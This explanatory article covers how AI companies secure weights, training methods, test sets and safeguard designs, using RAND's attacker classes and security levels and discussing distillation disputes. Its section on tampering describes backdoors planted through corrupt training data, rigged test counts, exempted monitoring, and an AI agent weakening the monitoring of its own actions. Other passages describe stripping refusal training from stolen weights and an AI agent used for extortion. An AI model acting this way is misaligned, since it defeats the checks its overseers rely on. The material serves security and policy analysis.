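# How AI companies protect sensitive information, and why it matters for AI safety

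## What AI companies keep secret and who tries to get it

Companies that develop advanced AI, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, try to keep ordinary business information secret, like contracts and customer records. They also try to protect material specific to AI: trained models, the knowledge of how to make them, and test results showing what they can do. Rival companies want this material because it is expensive to produce. Criminals can sell it or demand a ransom for it, and governments want it because they increasingly treat AI as a matter of national power.

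How well companies guard this information matters for safety as well as profit. A frontier model (one of the most capable models at a given time) may be able to help someone break into computer systems or plan an attack, so its developer adds safeguards (training, filters and monitoring) meant to stop such misuse. Anyone who copies the model can run it without those safeguards. But the measures that protect a company's secrets can also keep regulators, researchers and the public from learning what it knows about its models' dangers.

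### What the companies hold

A model's weights are the numbers that a computer adjusts during training. Once training ends, they are in effect the model. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, often split across several files that work only together. The servers that answer users' requests need the weights all the time, and researchers run experiments on them, but hardly anyone needs to read or copy them freely. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, makes this point and suggests interfaces that let people use the weights while making them harder to copy.

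Someone who steals the file of weights gets a working frontier model for a small fraction of what it cost to train. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models, compared with less than half a cent to generate about 750 words. The thief also needs computers to run the model on. They need its architecture too, which is the layout of the network that the weights fit into, but they may be able to infer that from the weights.

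Algorithmic insights are the know-how for building, training or running models better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up RAND study, sorts them by the stage of a model's life they apply to. Some apply to the main training, such as the transformer (the network design behind today's language models) or the scaling laws that relate a model's performance to its size, data and computing power. Others improve a model after its main training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare the model's answers, and their preferences steer further training. Still others make a finished model cheaper to run or get better answers from it. Researchers and engineers need these insights every day, and keep them in code, documents, slides and their own heads. An outsider who obtains them can save computing power,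 sometimes a great deal of it. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months because methods improved.

Source code holds much of this know-how in working form. Companies also protect details of their infrastructure, including how the network is connected, what each server holds, how staff log in, and whose software runs where. Engineers and IT staff need these details to do their jobs, but an intruder could use them to find their way around the network. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, adds that stolen secrets make a company vulnerable to better-informed sabotage.

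RAND points out that developers often scrape training data from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, so they never had exclusive control of it. Companies do keep secret how they select and clean the data, along with any material they paid experts to write or generated with other models. The staff who prepare training runs need access to all of this. A competitor that obtained it would save itself the work, and a copyright holder might find grounds for a lawsuit.

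Companies also keep unreleased models secret. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spent months inside their companies before release, partly for safety testing, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier*. A thief who took a model at that stage could have one ahead of anything on the market, possibly before its developer had finished the safeguards. Companies also protect their plans, including launch dates, budgets, chip orders and research priorities, which appear in documents that managers and finance staff share. A competitor could use these plans to time its own launch or to skip an approach that has already failed elsewhere.

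Private test sets are questions and tasks that evaluators hold back so that models cannot learn the answers in training. The Atlantic Council's *Securing AI Data Supply Chain* (2025) lists testing data separately from training data among seven data components whose risks policymakers should consider. The files may be small, and only the people who run the tests need them. If the questions leak into a model's training data, a high score no longer shows ability. Safeguard designs are documents and code that set out which requests a filter blocks and what triggers an alert. Safety engineers need them, but an outsider could use them to word a harmful request so that it gets past the filter. These designs are hard to classify because independent researchers need much the same information to check whether the filters work.

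That difficulty is greater for findings about dangerous capabilities. Suppose a company's testers find that a model can help with a hard step in making a pathogen, and they write a report that includes transcripts of the test. Safety staff and executives need the report to decide whether to release the model, and governments may be entitled to see it. An attacker who obtained it would learn which model to use and, from the transcripts, what to ask it. The transcripts would help an attacker much more than the conclusion alone.

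Models can also find security flaws in other organisations' software, so the company that ran the search holds a list of unfixed flaws. Specialists call a flaw a zero-day when neither the software's maker nor the wider security community knows about it, because the maker has had zero days to fix it. The maker needs the technical details quickly, because anyone else who gets them first might be able to break into any computer running that software.

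Finally, AI companies hold logs of customers' conversations, which record what people typed and what the model answered. The customer and a few support and safety staff need them. They may contain medical questions, unpublished code or passwords. In 2026 researchers at the security firm Dragos submitted about two million prompts to widely used AI services, each with a unique web address and decoy credentials that would raise an alarm if used. Third parties opened the addresses and tried the credentials, as BagheeraAltered (2026) recounts in *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them*. Dragos reported evidence of break-ins at providers, and evidence that marketplace companies, which pass requests along to AI models, read prompts without permission.

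Rivals can also use conversations for distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. They can get these conversations without breaking in. Anthropic said that Chinese laboratories had held 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Lawfare, a site on national security law. In September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of systematically extracting capabilities from American models in this way, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, judges that companies may find such direct querying simple enough to stop, but that buying other people's conversations is harder to catch.

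### Why weights and insights differ

A thief needs nearly all of a model's weights to use them, because each number is useful only in combination with the rest. A model with a large part missing produces nonsense. The thief therefore has to move terabytes of data past whatever monitoring the company has, and RAND considers the file's size an advantage for the defender. The weights also need to be in only a few places, so a company can keep them on servers and off all laptops.

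An insight can be as short as one sentence or, as the speaker in the FAR.AI talk noted, a couple of lines of code. Some of the security and AI experts at a workshop held by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues said that an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Employees who leave also keep what they understand, even after they return their laptops.

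Some insights are much bulkier. A custom training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines of code, which nobody memorises. How easy an insight is to defend also depends on how many people need it for their work and whether outsiders can guess it from the product. Once companies began selling reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, competitors could see the basic idea. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend.

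Stolen weights and stolen insights also benefit a thief in different ways. A thief can use weights immediately, but they are a single model that newer ones will overtake. An insight has no effect until somebody builds with it, but it can then improve every model they train afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues imagine an adversary who had obtained reinforcement learning from human feedback before it was published. The adversary would not have gained a model to deploy, but would have had a lasting advantage in every model it went on to make. Using a training recipe like this requires chips, data and engineers, though a thief without them could sell the recipe to someone who has them.

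The Chinese company DeepSeek shows that better methods can largely make up for scarce hardware. Its V3 and R1 models rivalled leading American ones on several benchmarks with roughly a tenth of the computing power, partly thanks to new algorithms. (Its widely quoted figure of $5.6 million covered only the final training run of V3. Analysts put the company's total spending on hardware well above $500 million.) Stolen methods could also help small groups. Methods applied after training often need little computing power, so a few people could use one to strengthen a model that anybody can download.

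Weights and insights partly overlap, because someone who studies stolen weights closely can learn some of the methods used to produce them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore treat protecting the weights as the base and add measures to protect insights on top.

### Theft, leaks, accidents and sabotage

Theft is the deliberate taking of material to use or sell it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judge theft by whether the company authorised the transfer, so the thief may well be an employee with a valid password. In a leak, a person with legitimate access deliberately passes material to people the company did not choose, often journalists or the public, and not necessarily for money. Many writers use "leak" more loosely for any escape of information. Accidental exposure is unintended, as when a storage folder has the wrong settings or a researcher says too much at a conference. These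 cases differ in motive and blame, but the result can be equally permanent. RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

A saboteur alters, damages or disables something, and nothing has to leave the company. For example, a saboteur might slip corrupt examples into training data so that the finished model misbehaves. Security specialists say that theft, leaks and exposure harm confidentiality, while sabotage harms integrity (whether data and systems are as they should be) or availability (whether they work when people need them).

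A simple example of a theft illustrates most of the other terms. An attacker sends an engineer a message that seems to come from the IT department. Deceiving a person to gain access is called social engineering, and doing it with a fake message is called phishing. The engineer types in a password, which gives the attacker the engineer's credentials, the passwords and digital keys that prove identity to a computer. The attacker logs in, exploits a flaw to obtain wider permissions (privilege escalation), finds the file and sends it out of the network (exfiltration). Each of these techniques is an attack vector. The attacker could instead have corrupted software that the company buys, which is a supply chain attack, or bribed the engineer, which is a form of human intelligence. An engineer who takes the bribe is an insider threat, meaning someone who misuses legitimate access. An air gap, the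 absence of any network connection to the outside, would have stopped the phishing attack but would not necessarily have stopped a bribed engineer.

### Five classes of attacker

Public discussion focuses mostly on Chinese organisations, but IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, also names Russia, Persian Gulf states and corporate competitors. In July 2026, former officials told a committee of the US Congress that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*, 2026). The companies are spending more in response. Anthropic, for example, hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in roughly the first ten months of 2026, compared with nine in all of 2024 (Ma, *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, 2026).

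To compare such different opponents, RAND ranks them by operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5. It pairs each class with a security level, from SL1 to SL5, that should probably stop opponents in that class.

| Class | Roughly comparable to | Time | Budget | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise | Days | Up to $1,000 | A hobbyist trying targets at random |
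| OC2 | One broadly capable professional | Weeks | Up to $10,000 | A lone hacker looking for an easy victim |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals; also a single insider | Months | Up to $1 million | A well-known criminal group, or a disgruntled researcher |
| OC4 | 100 specialists with a state's resources | A year | Up to $10 million | A routine operation by a leading intelligence agency |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states |

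RAND does not place past breaches on the scale, but some fit fairly naturally. Lapsus$, the group that stole source code from Microsoft, looks like OC3. So does the former Google engineer whom US prosecutors indicted in 2024 for stealing AI trade secrets. *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (Axios, 2026) mentions the engineer's case. Stuxnet, the malicious program that wrecked centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, is about the closest publicly known case to OC5, though it was sabotage rather than theft.

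RAND puts a gang of ten hackers and one unhappy employee in the same class because a robust defence against either costs about the same, even though the measures only partly overlap. The classes describe operations, and the same state can mount operations of more than one class. The top cyber powers can each run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year and save OC5 operations for a handful of targets, so a company's exposure depends on how badly a government wants what the company has. The budgets understate what states can do because they leave out tools and access that an agency built up over decades and can reuse.

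Attackers in a low class can still do harm. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judged several methods feasible even for OC1, including using exposed passwords, exploiting misconfigured systems and social engineering. All of these depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

AI is making attackers harder to place on this scale. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent in 2025 to extort 17 organisations in a month. The agent scanned for weak points, broke into networks, took the data and wrote the ransom notes, with demands of up to $500,000. The criminal's skill and headcount fit OC1 or OC2, but the campaign looks more like the work of a gang. Anthropic has also seen difficult techniques, such as moving through a network after the first break-in, spread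 to a wider range of attackers who use AI. At the top of the scale, Sulmeyer writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (2026) that the difficulty of assembling enough experts is one of the things that have held back large cyberattacks.

RAND's definitions can account for some of this, because they describe each class of attacker by comparison. A lone criminal whose software does the work of ten professionals belongs in OC3. But the number of people in each class changes, so a company that planned for a few dozen capable gangs may have to plan for many more.

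## How theft and leaks affect the risks from AI

A company that loses a model to one of these attackers loses money and some of its advantage over rivals. Showing that the public is also in more danger takes further argument, and four arguments are common. A thief can use the model without its safeguards. The developer has less time for safety work because a rival is suddenly close behind. An intruder who changes data or code can make safety tests worthless. And a company cannot hold back a model that somebody else already has. There is a serious objection to each argument, and most of the arguments depend on how capable the model is.

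### Using a model without its safeguards

Most people use a frontier model through its developer's website or through an API, which lets other software send requests to the model. Either way, the developer can screen each request, refuse it, and close the account that sent it. If users find a wording that gets past a filter, the developer can fix the filter for everyone at once or withdraw the model. A thief who runs a copy on private machines avoids these controls, because the filters are separate programs that the thief can leave out.

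Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and a stolen copy starts out with that training. But anyone who has the weights can often reverse it easily, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the British government's AI Security Institute. One model the institute tested, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused hacking tasks, but the testers got around this by asking again a few times.

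How much harm a theft or leak causes depends on what the model can do. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, a short guide for people entering the field, lists some of the worst cases, including terrorists who use a model without safeguards to make a biological weapon and a government that uses one to make its rule permanent. These cases depend on the thief getting help from the model that is unavailable elsewhere. If the model is no more helpful than a good textbook, removing its safeguards changes little.

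Much of what a thief would gain soon becomes available for free. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, follow the best closed models by some months. AISI found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, was about as good at short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. In longer simulated attacks, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. That put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, found an average gap of four months in general ability in early 2026. So someone who stole Opus 4.6 in its first week would have had about four months before anyone could download a model with similar skill at short hacking tasks.

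The gap is wider for some skills than for others. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, scored 158 on Epoch AI's index of general ability, against 163 for Claude Fable 5, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the American think tank SCSP. Kimi K3 was much further behind when the British and American governments' testing institutes measured how well it could exploit known flaws in the Chrome browser. It scored 32.2%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Public benchmarks may also make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private tests and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

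Nobody can recall model weights once they have been stolen or openly released. After an open release, however, defenders as well as attackers have the model, governments can measure what it does, and researchers can examine the weights, which some kinds of safety research require. The developer also knows in advance that it will lose control of the model and can test it accordingly. The developer of a stolen model was counting on filters and monitoring instead. If only the thief knows that the copy exists, nobody else prepares for its use. Fewer people can misuse a stolen model than an openly released one if the thief keeps it private, but if the thief posts it online, the public gets a model that its developer never prepared for release in that form.

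AISI regards the gap between closed and open models as preparation time. Organisations with access to the best closed models can use them to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have an equally capable model without safeguards. A few months is enough to repair a lot of software, but it may not be enough to prepare for biological attacks, where the defences include vaccine stockpiles and screening of DNA orders. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found little concrete evidence on how well such measures would work against risks from AI.

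Open-weight models therefore weaken the argument for protecting any one model over the long term. They have less effect on the argument for protecting a company's newest model, because by the time an open model catches up with it, the company usually has a better one.

### Gaining ability through distillation

Open models might lag further behind closed models if their developers could not learn from the closed ones. They can do so without stealing any weights through distillation, which means training one model to imitate another. In the form Google researchers developed in 2015, a small model learned to reproduce the probabilities a larger model gave to each possible answer. Companies that sell access to language models do not reveal enough of these probabilities for this method, so rivals now train their models on the written answers alone.

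Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University did this on a small scale in 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with a second OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to further train an Alibaba model. Reuters described the project in a review of more than 300 Chinese documents, which AsiaOne published as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026). A developer can also use the stronger model to grade the weaker one's answers.

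In distillation, the weaker model learns only what the questions bring out of the stronger one. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who leads a research centre at Georgetown University, said in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that distillation can speed up or replace parts of training but cannot steal a whole model, and that a company that distils still needs a model to train and chips to train it on. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert describes another limit in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. The best models now depend on large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the results. The model has to make these attempts itself, and producing them takes most of the computing power.

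Distillation is also common practice. Google distils its large Gemini models into the cheaper Flash versions, and academics distil commercial models with little objection. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using outputs to build competing models. The argument with China is mainly about companies that ignore those terms, hide who they are and distil on a very large scale.

In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (September 2026), three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies said the Chinese government probably knew. The companies bought access through resellers known as transfer stations, which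 helped them evade regional restrictions, and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. When a provider blocked one route, their software switched to another. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. They advised American developers to look for unusual patterns of use, share what they found, and subtly change the answers they give suspected distillers to make those answers less useful as training data.

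China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day that the allegations were groundless. It called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, accused Washington of seeking a monopoly over computing power, and promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. Chen and Li (2026) reported the reply in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, for the state newspaper Global Times, and added that the agencies had provided no evidence. The ministry had already said in July that many American companies distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). In talks that month, however, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments, a US official told Reuters.

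Parts of the advisory's timeline are hard to reconcile. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. Epoch AI dates GPT-5 to August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to September 2025, months after R1 came out. DeepSeek released a later version of V3 in December 2025, so the agencies may have described several distillation campaigns as one.

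The basic claim of large-scale querying has more support, because Anthropic has published its own counts. It first reported 16 million exchanges, mostly from MiniMax (13 million) and Moonshot AI (3.4 million), with 150,000 from DeepSeek. It later attributed more than 28.8 million others to Alibaba, as SCSP notes. These counts are specific, though they are one company's allegations about its competitors.

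People disagree much more about how far distillation explains China's progress. The US official who spoke to Reuters said Washington considers it the main reason that Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Jamestown's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, a study of Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026, calls distillation essential to the models' rise. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner thinks public information cannot settle this, but doubts that distillation is the main factor.

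Lambert estimated that the exchanges by Moonshot AI and MiniMax totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens. He compared this with a 20-billion-token dataset used to refine Olmo 3, an openly published model, and concluded that the Claude data could have made a meaningful difference. DeepSeek's share was too small to matter. He still did not think distillation was crucial to what these companies can do, but he wrote before Anthropic reported Alibaba's exchanges, which outnumber all the others combined. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) also accepts that a frontier model's outputs are a very good starting point for training a model to reason, but denies that they are the main source of Chinese progress.

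The timing partly supports the sceptics. On SCSP's approximate reading of Epoch AI's index, the best Chinese model was 26 points behind the best American one in September 2023 and only 3 points behind in January 2025. By November 2025 the gap had grown to 9. The agencies date the campaigns from late 2024 onwards, so Chinese companies seem to have done much of their catching up before the campaigns and then lost ground during them. But earlier distillation may have gone unnoticed, and the gap might have grown further without distillation. SCSP also warns that one cannot tell from these scores how much of China's progress came from distillation and how much from its own engineering.

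Protecting a model's weights does not prevent distillation, which trains a new model on the original's outputs. Dangerous abilities may transfer poorly this way, because a model that refuses to write an attack produces no example to train on. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's poor result at exploiting flaws. But a distilled model also lacks the original developer's filters, and Kimi K3 helped the testers develop exploits without resistance. Distillation also benefits military users. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military researchers had trained systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026).

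### Losing a lead that could pay for safety work

Suppose a developer is a year ahead of its nearest rival. It could spend three months testing a new model, or rebuild a weak safeguard, and still release first. If the rival steals the model's weights, the lead shrinks to the time the rival needs to get the model running. Every extra month of testing then puts the developer at risk of falling behind the rival, which may test less. The developer regains some of its lead with its next model, unless the rival steals that one too or has already taken the methods for building it.

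This argument becomes much stronger if models can do AI research. Frontier companies increasingly use their own models, including unreleased ones, to automate their work, and Toner notes that many researchers expect this could lead to a feedback loop in which AI builds better AI at increasing speed. A stolen model is valuable even if it can't do research, but one that can would give the thief much more help building the next model, and a difference of a few months could then grow into a very large difference in ability. *Securing AI from exfiltration* includes the possibility that a state or company runs such a loop on a stolen model without proper controls and loses control of the result.

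However, a company with a lead does not have to use it to improve safety. According to Toner, the leading companies plan to continue past human-level AI to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A company that kept its weights from every Chinese rival would also still have close American competitors. In May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Meta's Muse Spark were within about four points of one another on Epoch AI's index, which is roughly the uncertainty in each score. Open-weight models were on average eight points behind the best closed models.

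By preventing theft, security therefore preserves a developer's option to slow down. Whether the developer uses that option depends on other things, such as laws, agreements among companies, and commitments its managers are willing to keep when a competitor is about to launch.

### Tampering with training and tests

An intruder can also make a model more dangerous without taking anything. Before a release, a company trains the model, tests it, and sets up monitoring to catch what the tests missed. Each step relies on data and code that an intruder might change. Corrupt training examples, for instance, could give the model a backdoor, which means it behaves normally except when a certain phrase appears. The testers would not know the phrase, so the model would pass, and the intruder could use the phrase after release. An intruder with access to the testing code could make it miscount failures,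 and one with access to the monitoring system could exempt an account from alerts. The company would then unknowingly make false claims about the model's safety.

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 experts from industry, government and elsewhere what the field should work on. The experts gave the highest importance score to a national strategy for deterring states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems. They also worried that AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, could act against the systems they run on. An agent with permission to edit code might be able to weaken the monitoring of its own actions without help from a human intruder. The rankings reflect expert opinion, not how often tampering happens. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for companies that sell related services.

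The danger from tampering depends less on the model's abilities than the other dangers do. A fairly ordinary model with a backdoor can do harm if a bank or hospital relies on it. Tampering that involves a very capable model could do more harm, because a false test result could persuade the developer to release a model it would otherwise have withheld.

Secrecy can make this problem worse. If only the company can run the tests, nobody outside can repeat them and notice if the results are wrong. A company that invents a good way to find backdoors and keeps it secret also leaves every other developer's models exposed. Fear of distillation has probably hindered outside research already. Google stopped showing users the reasoning that Gemini works through before it answers, even though some prominent early research had built on it. Lambert writes in Interconnects that distillation was the likely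 reason.

Toner argues that companies can disclose most of what the public needs without giving away trade secrets. This includes the results of tests for dangerous abilities, the goals developers train models to pursue, and their reasons for believing the risks are under control. It is easier to publish conclusions without revealing secrets than to publish test transcripts, so companies have to decide case by case what to release.

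Preventing tampering mainly requires strict limits on who can change data and code. A company can set these limits and still let outsiders read its tests and check its results, so the danger of tampering is a poor reason to keep safety methods secret.

### Keeping a promise to pause or restrict a model

A company may decide that a model is too dangerous for general release and offer it only to vetted customers, or it may pause training until it understands a problem better. If someone then steals the weights, these limits apply only to the company. A thief could even keep training the stolen copy during the pause and move ahead of the developer. This risk gives a company less reason to promise a pause, and gives its rivals less reason to match one.

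This argument applies only to models capable enough for someone to want to restrict them. Competition also limits it, since other developers may build an equally capable model themselves. Based on the 2026 figures for general ability and hacking, one company's restriction would keep such abilities from the public for between a few months and most of a year. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* doubts that gated releases would change much in China either. It predicts that losing access to American models would be a temporary setback for some companies, mostly the smaller independent ones. Good security can keep a restriction from failing immediately, but the restriction can last longer only if other developers agree to something similar.

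The more serious worry is who holds power while a restriction lasts. A company that can keep a very capable model to itself decides who can use it, and may share that decision only with its government. Organisations outside the chosen group have to defend themselves with weaker tools. Clem Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, argues that openly available systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* contrasts his argument with the view of another expert, Papadatos, that attackers adapt faster. A hospital, for example, cannot change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can.

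Theft does little to spread this power more fairly, because the organisations most able to steal a frontier model and run it at scale are already powerful states and large companies. An open release does spread access, but attackers get access too, and the release cannot be undone. Outside oversight is a more promising answer to worries about concentrated power. Toner points out that the US Congress and the executive branch have little visibility into the systems private companies are developing. She suggests that companies report national-security test results directly to the government, and let independent auditors check other sensitive claims on company premises under a confidentiality agreement.

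## Sorting information and limiting who can see it

An employee can leak only the information they can access, and a thief who takes over their account is at first limited to the same information. At an AI company, employees can sometimes access a great deal. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with an invented researcher, Dr. Chen, whose team decides what training data to collect next. Another team has found a training recipe that saves hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing power, and she wants to know how well it works with different kinds of data. She asks a colleague on that team, who pastes the whole recipe into a channel on Slack, a workplace chat service, where dozens of employees can read it. She then saves it on her laptop. A thief can now get the recipe by breaking into any one of those employees' accounts, and the company has no way to count the copies.

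Under a need-to-know rule, people see only what their own work requires. Dr. Chen needed one fact about the recipe, so she would have received only that fact. To apply the rule, a company has to know what information it holds, how much harm each item could do, and who needs it.

### From the inventory to the last day of access

The company first lists what information it holds and where the copies are. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't assign each type of insight its own protective measures, because the same insight often exists in several forms, and restricting access to code doesn't protect slides that describe the same insight. The company also has to list its accounts and what each can open. Plumb (2026), in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*, quotes Erik Avakian, a former head of information security for the state of Pennsylvania, who advises companies to map the access that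 accounts actually have rather than what managers assume they have.

Someone then grades each item by how much harm its disclosure would do. A company might use four grades: public (a published paper), internal (an office seating plan), confidential (a customer's contract) and restricted (an unreleased training recipe). Parts of one document may need different grades. In a report on a model's dangerous capabilities, the conclusion might be confidential and the test transcripts restricted, so it makes sense to store them separately.

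An insight should get a higher grade if it works on many kinds of model, because a thief could then use it more widely. Some insights give an advantage for weeks and others for years, so each grade needs a review date. Grading everything as restricted is no safer, because many employees would then need restricted access to do their jobs.

Each item also needs an owner, a named person who decides who may see it. The head of the team that produced it is the obvious choice, since they know what it reveals. But they may also have reasons to keep it from critics, so anyone they refuse needs someone else to appeal to.

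The owner grants access for a task or a role. Reading and changing a file should be separate permissions, since someone who needs to read it may not need to change it. Software can also check conditions such as whether the request comes from a company laptop, and it logs who opened or copied each file. Logs can't stop a theft, but someone who reviews them can notice that an engineer has started downloading another team's documents.

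Companies easily forget to remove access when a person changes teams or leaves, because the leftover access inconveniences nobody. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted experts who counted former employees among the risks that even an amateur attacker could exploit. Access that expires on its own is safer than access that somebody must remember to cancel. GitHub, a service that stores code, gives some programs keys that expire after an hour.

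### RAND's five levels for protecting insights

How strictly a company should apply these measures depends on which attackers it wants to keep out. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels, matched to RAND's five classes of attacker. A company can choose different levels for its insights and its weights, such as level 2 for insights and level 4 for weights if it thinks attackers mainly want the weights.

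The levels cover 44 methods of attack in nine categories, including software flaws, stolen passwords, bribery, eavesdropping, break-ins and corrupted supplies. Of these, 38 come from RAND's earlier work on model weights. The other six matter mainly because people can communicate an insight in words or pictures. They include coaxing a researcher to talk, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, learning from former employees, and corrupting training data so that the finished model reveals the company's methods.

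Level 1 is ordinary security, with strong logins and encrypted messages but no information barriers between teams. Level 2 introduces need-to-know access, which depends mostly on managers' judgement. The company keeps lists of who may see sensitive work, sets permissions by role, encrypts the devices that hold the work, and follows a set procedure when people leave. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also include protection for whistleblowers at this level. They expect these measures to cost little and think many companies may already have them.

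At level 3, the company formally grades its information and divides it into compartments, each with a codeword that doesn't reveal its contents. Staff sign a separate confidentiality agreement for each compartment they enter. Software enforces the boundaries, restricts copying and screenshots, and monitors what passes between compartments. Researchers can't use their own devices or plug in removable drives. Staff notice these constraints, but defence contractors already work under similar ones.

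Level 5 would make the company more like an intelligence agency. The most sensitive compartments occupy isolated buildings, shielded so that nobody outside can pick up stray signals from the equipment. These buildings can take years to plan and construct. Nobody works in two of these compartments at once, and anyone who moves between them may have to wait out a cooling-off period. Each compartment buys its equipment through separate suppliers, so one compromised delivery cannot expose them all. Staff cannot work on the insights from home, and some may have to live on site.

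Brass-Gershovich and colleagues follow Dr. Chen's request through every level:

| Level | How Dr. Chen gets her answer | What an intruder in her team's systems gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | She opens the other team's repository and reads the whole recipe | Her team's files, and the recipe too |
| 2 | Her manager asks the other team's lead, who sends a summary | Her team's files and the summary |
| 3 | A cleared researcher writes a summary that omits the techniques, the recipe's owner approves it, and software logs the transfer | The same, but requests to many compartments set off an alert |
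| 4 | Two people approve the summary, which carries a mark unique to her copy | The same, but a leaked copy can be traced, and separate encryption keys protect the recipe |
| 5 | Administrators pass on her request, and two people carry the summary out on a removable drive | The same, with no network connection to the recipe |

Dr. Chen gets much the same answer at level 2 and above. The higher levels make it harder for an intruder to go further, but also for her to ask a follow-up question.

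These levels rest mainly on expert judgement. In a May 2025 workshop and written submissions, twenty people rated how feasible each attack was and how well the defences would work. Most were specialists in security or espionage. Only one listed expertise in AI research and only one in AI safety, so the panel was better placed to judge what stops an attacker than how much restriction a research team can tolerate. The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 and about the need for compartments, but disagreed about costly physical measures, such as soundproofing and shielded buildings. Some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted these were worth the money, while most with an intelligence background thought them essential for defending against states.

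### What OpenAI and Meta have done

OpenAI restricts information to staff who need to know it, a practice it calls "tenting." Only staff on a tented project's clearance list may see its code and data or talk about it. In 2024 the company tented o1, its first reasoning model, under the codename Strawberry. The model's developers could discuss the project only with colleagues who also had clearance, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*. Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* adds that the rule covered conversations in the office's communal spaces.

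Some staff found this almost impossible to work with. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). The same person said that OpenAI later began clearing people for only the parts they needed. This is closer to need-to-know, because in an all-or-nothing tent, anyone who needs one detail has to be given access to everything in it.

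SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI sped up its efforts to tighten security after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, amid claims that DeepSeek had trained R1 on ChatGPT's outputs. OpenAI says it was not responding to a specific incident. DeepSeek can't be the original reason for tenting (limiting a project's details to approved staff), because OpenAI had already tented o1 in 2024. Tenting also wouldn't prevent distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs.

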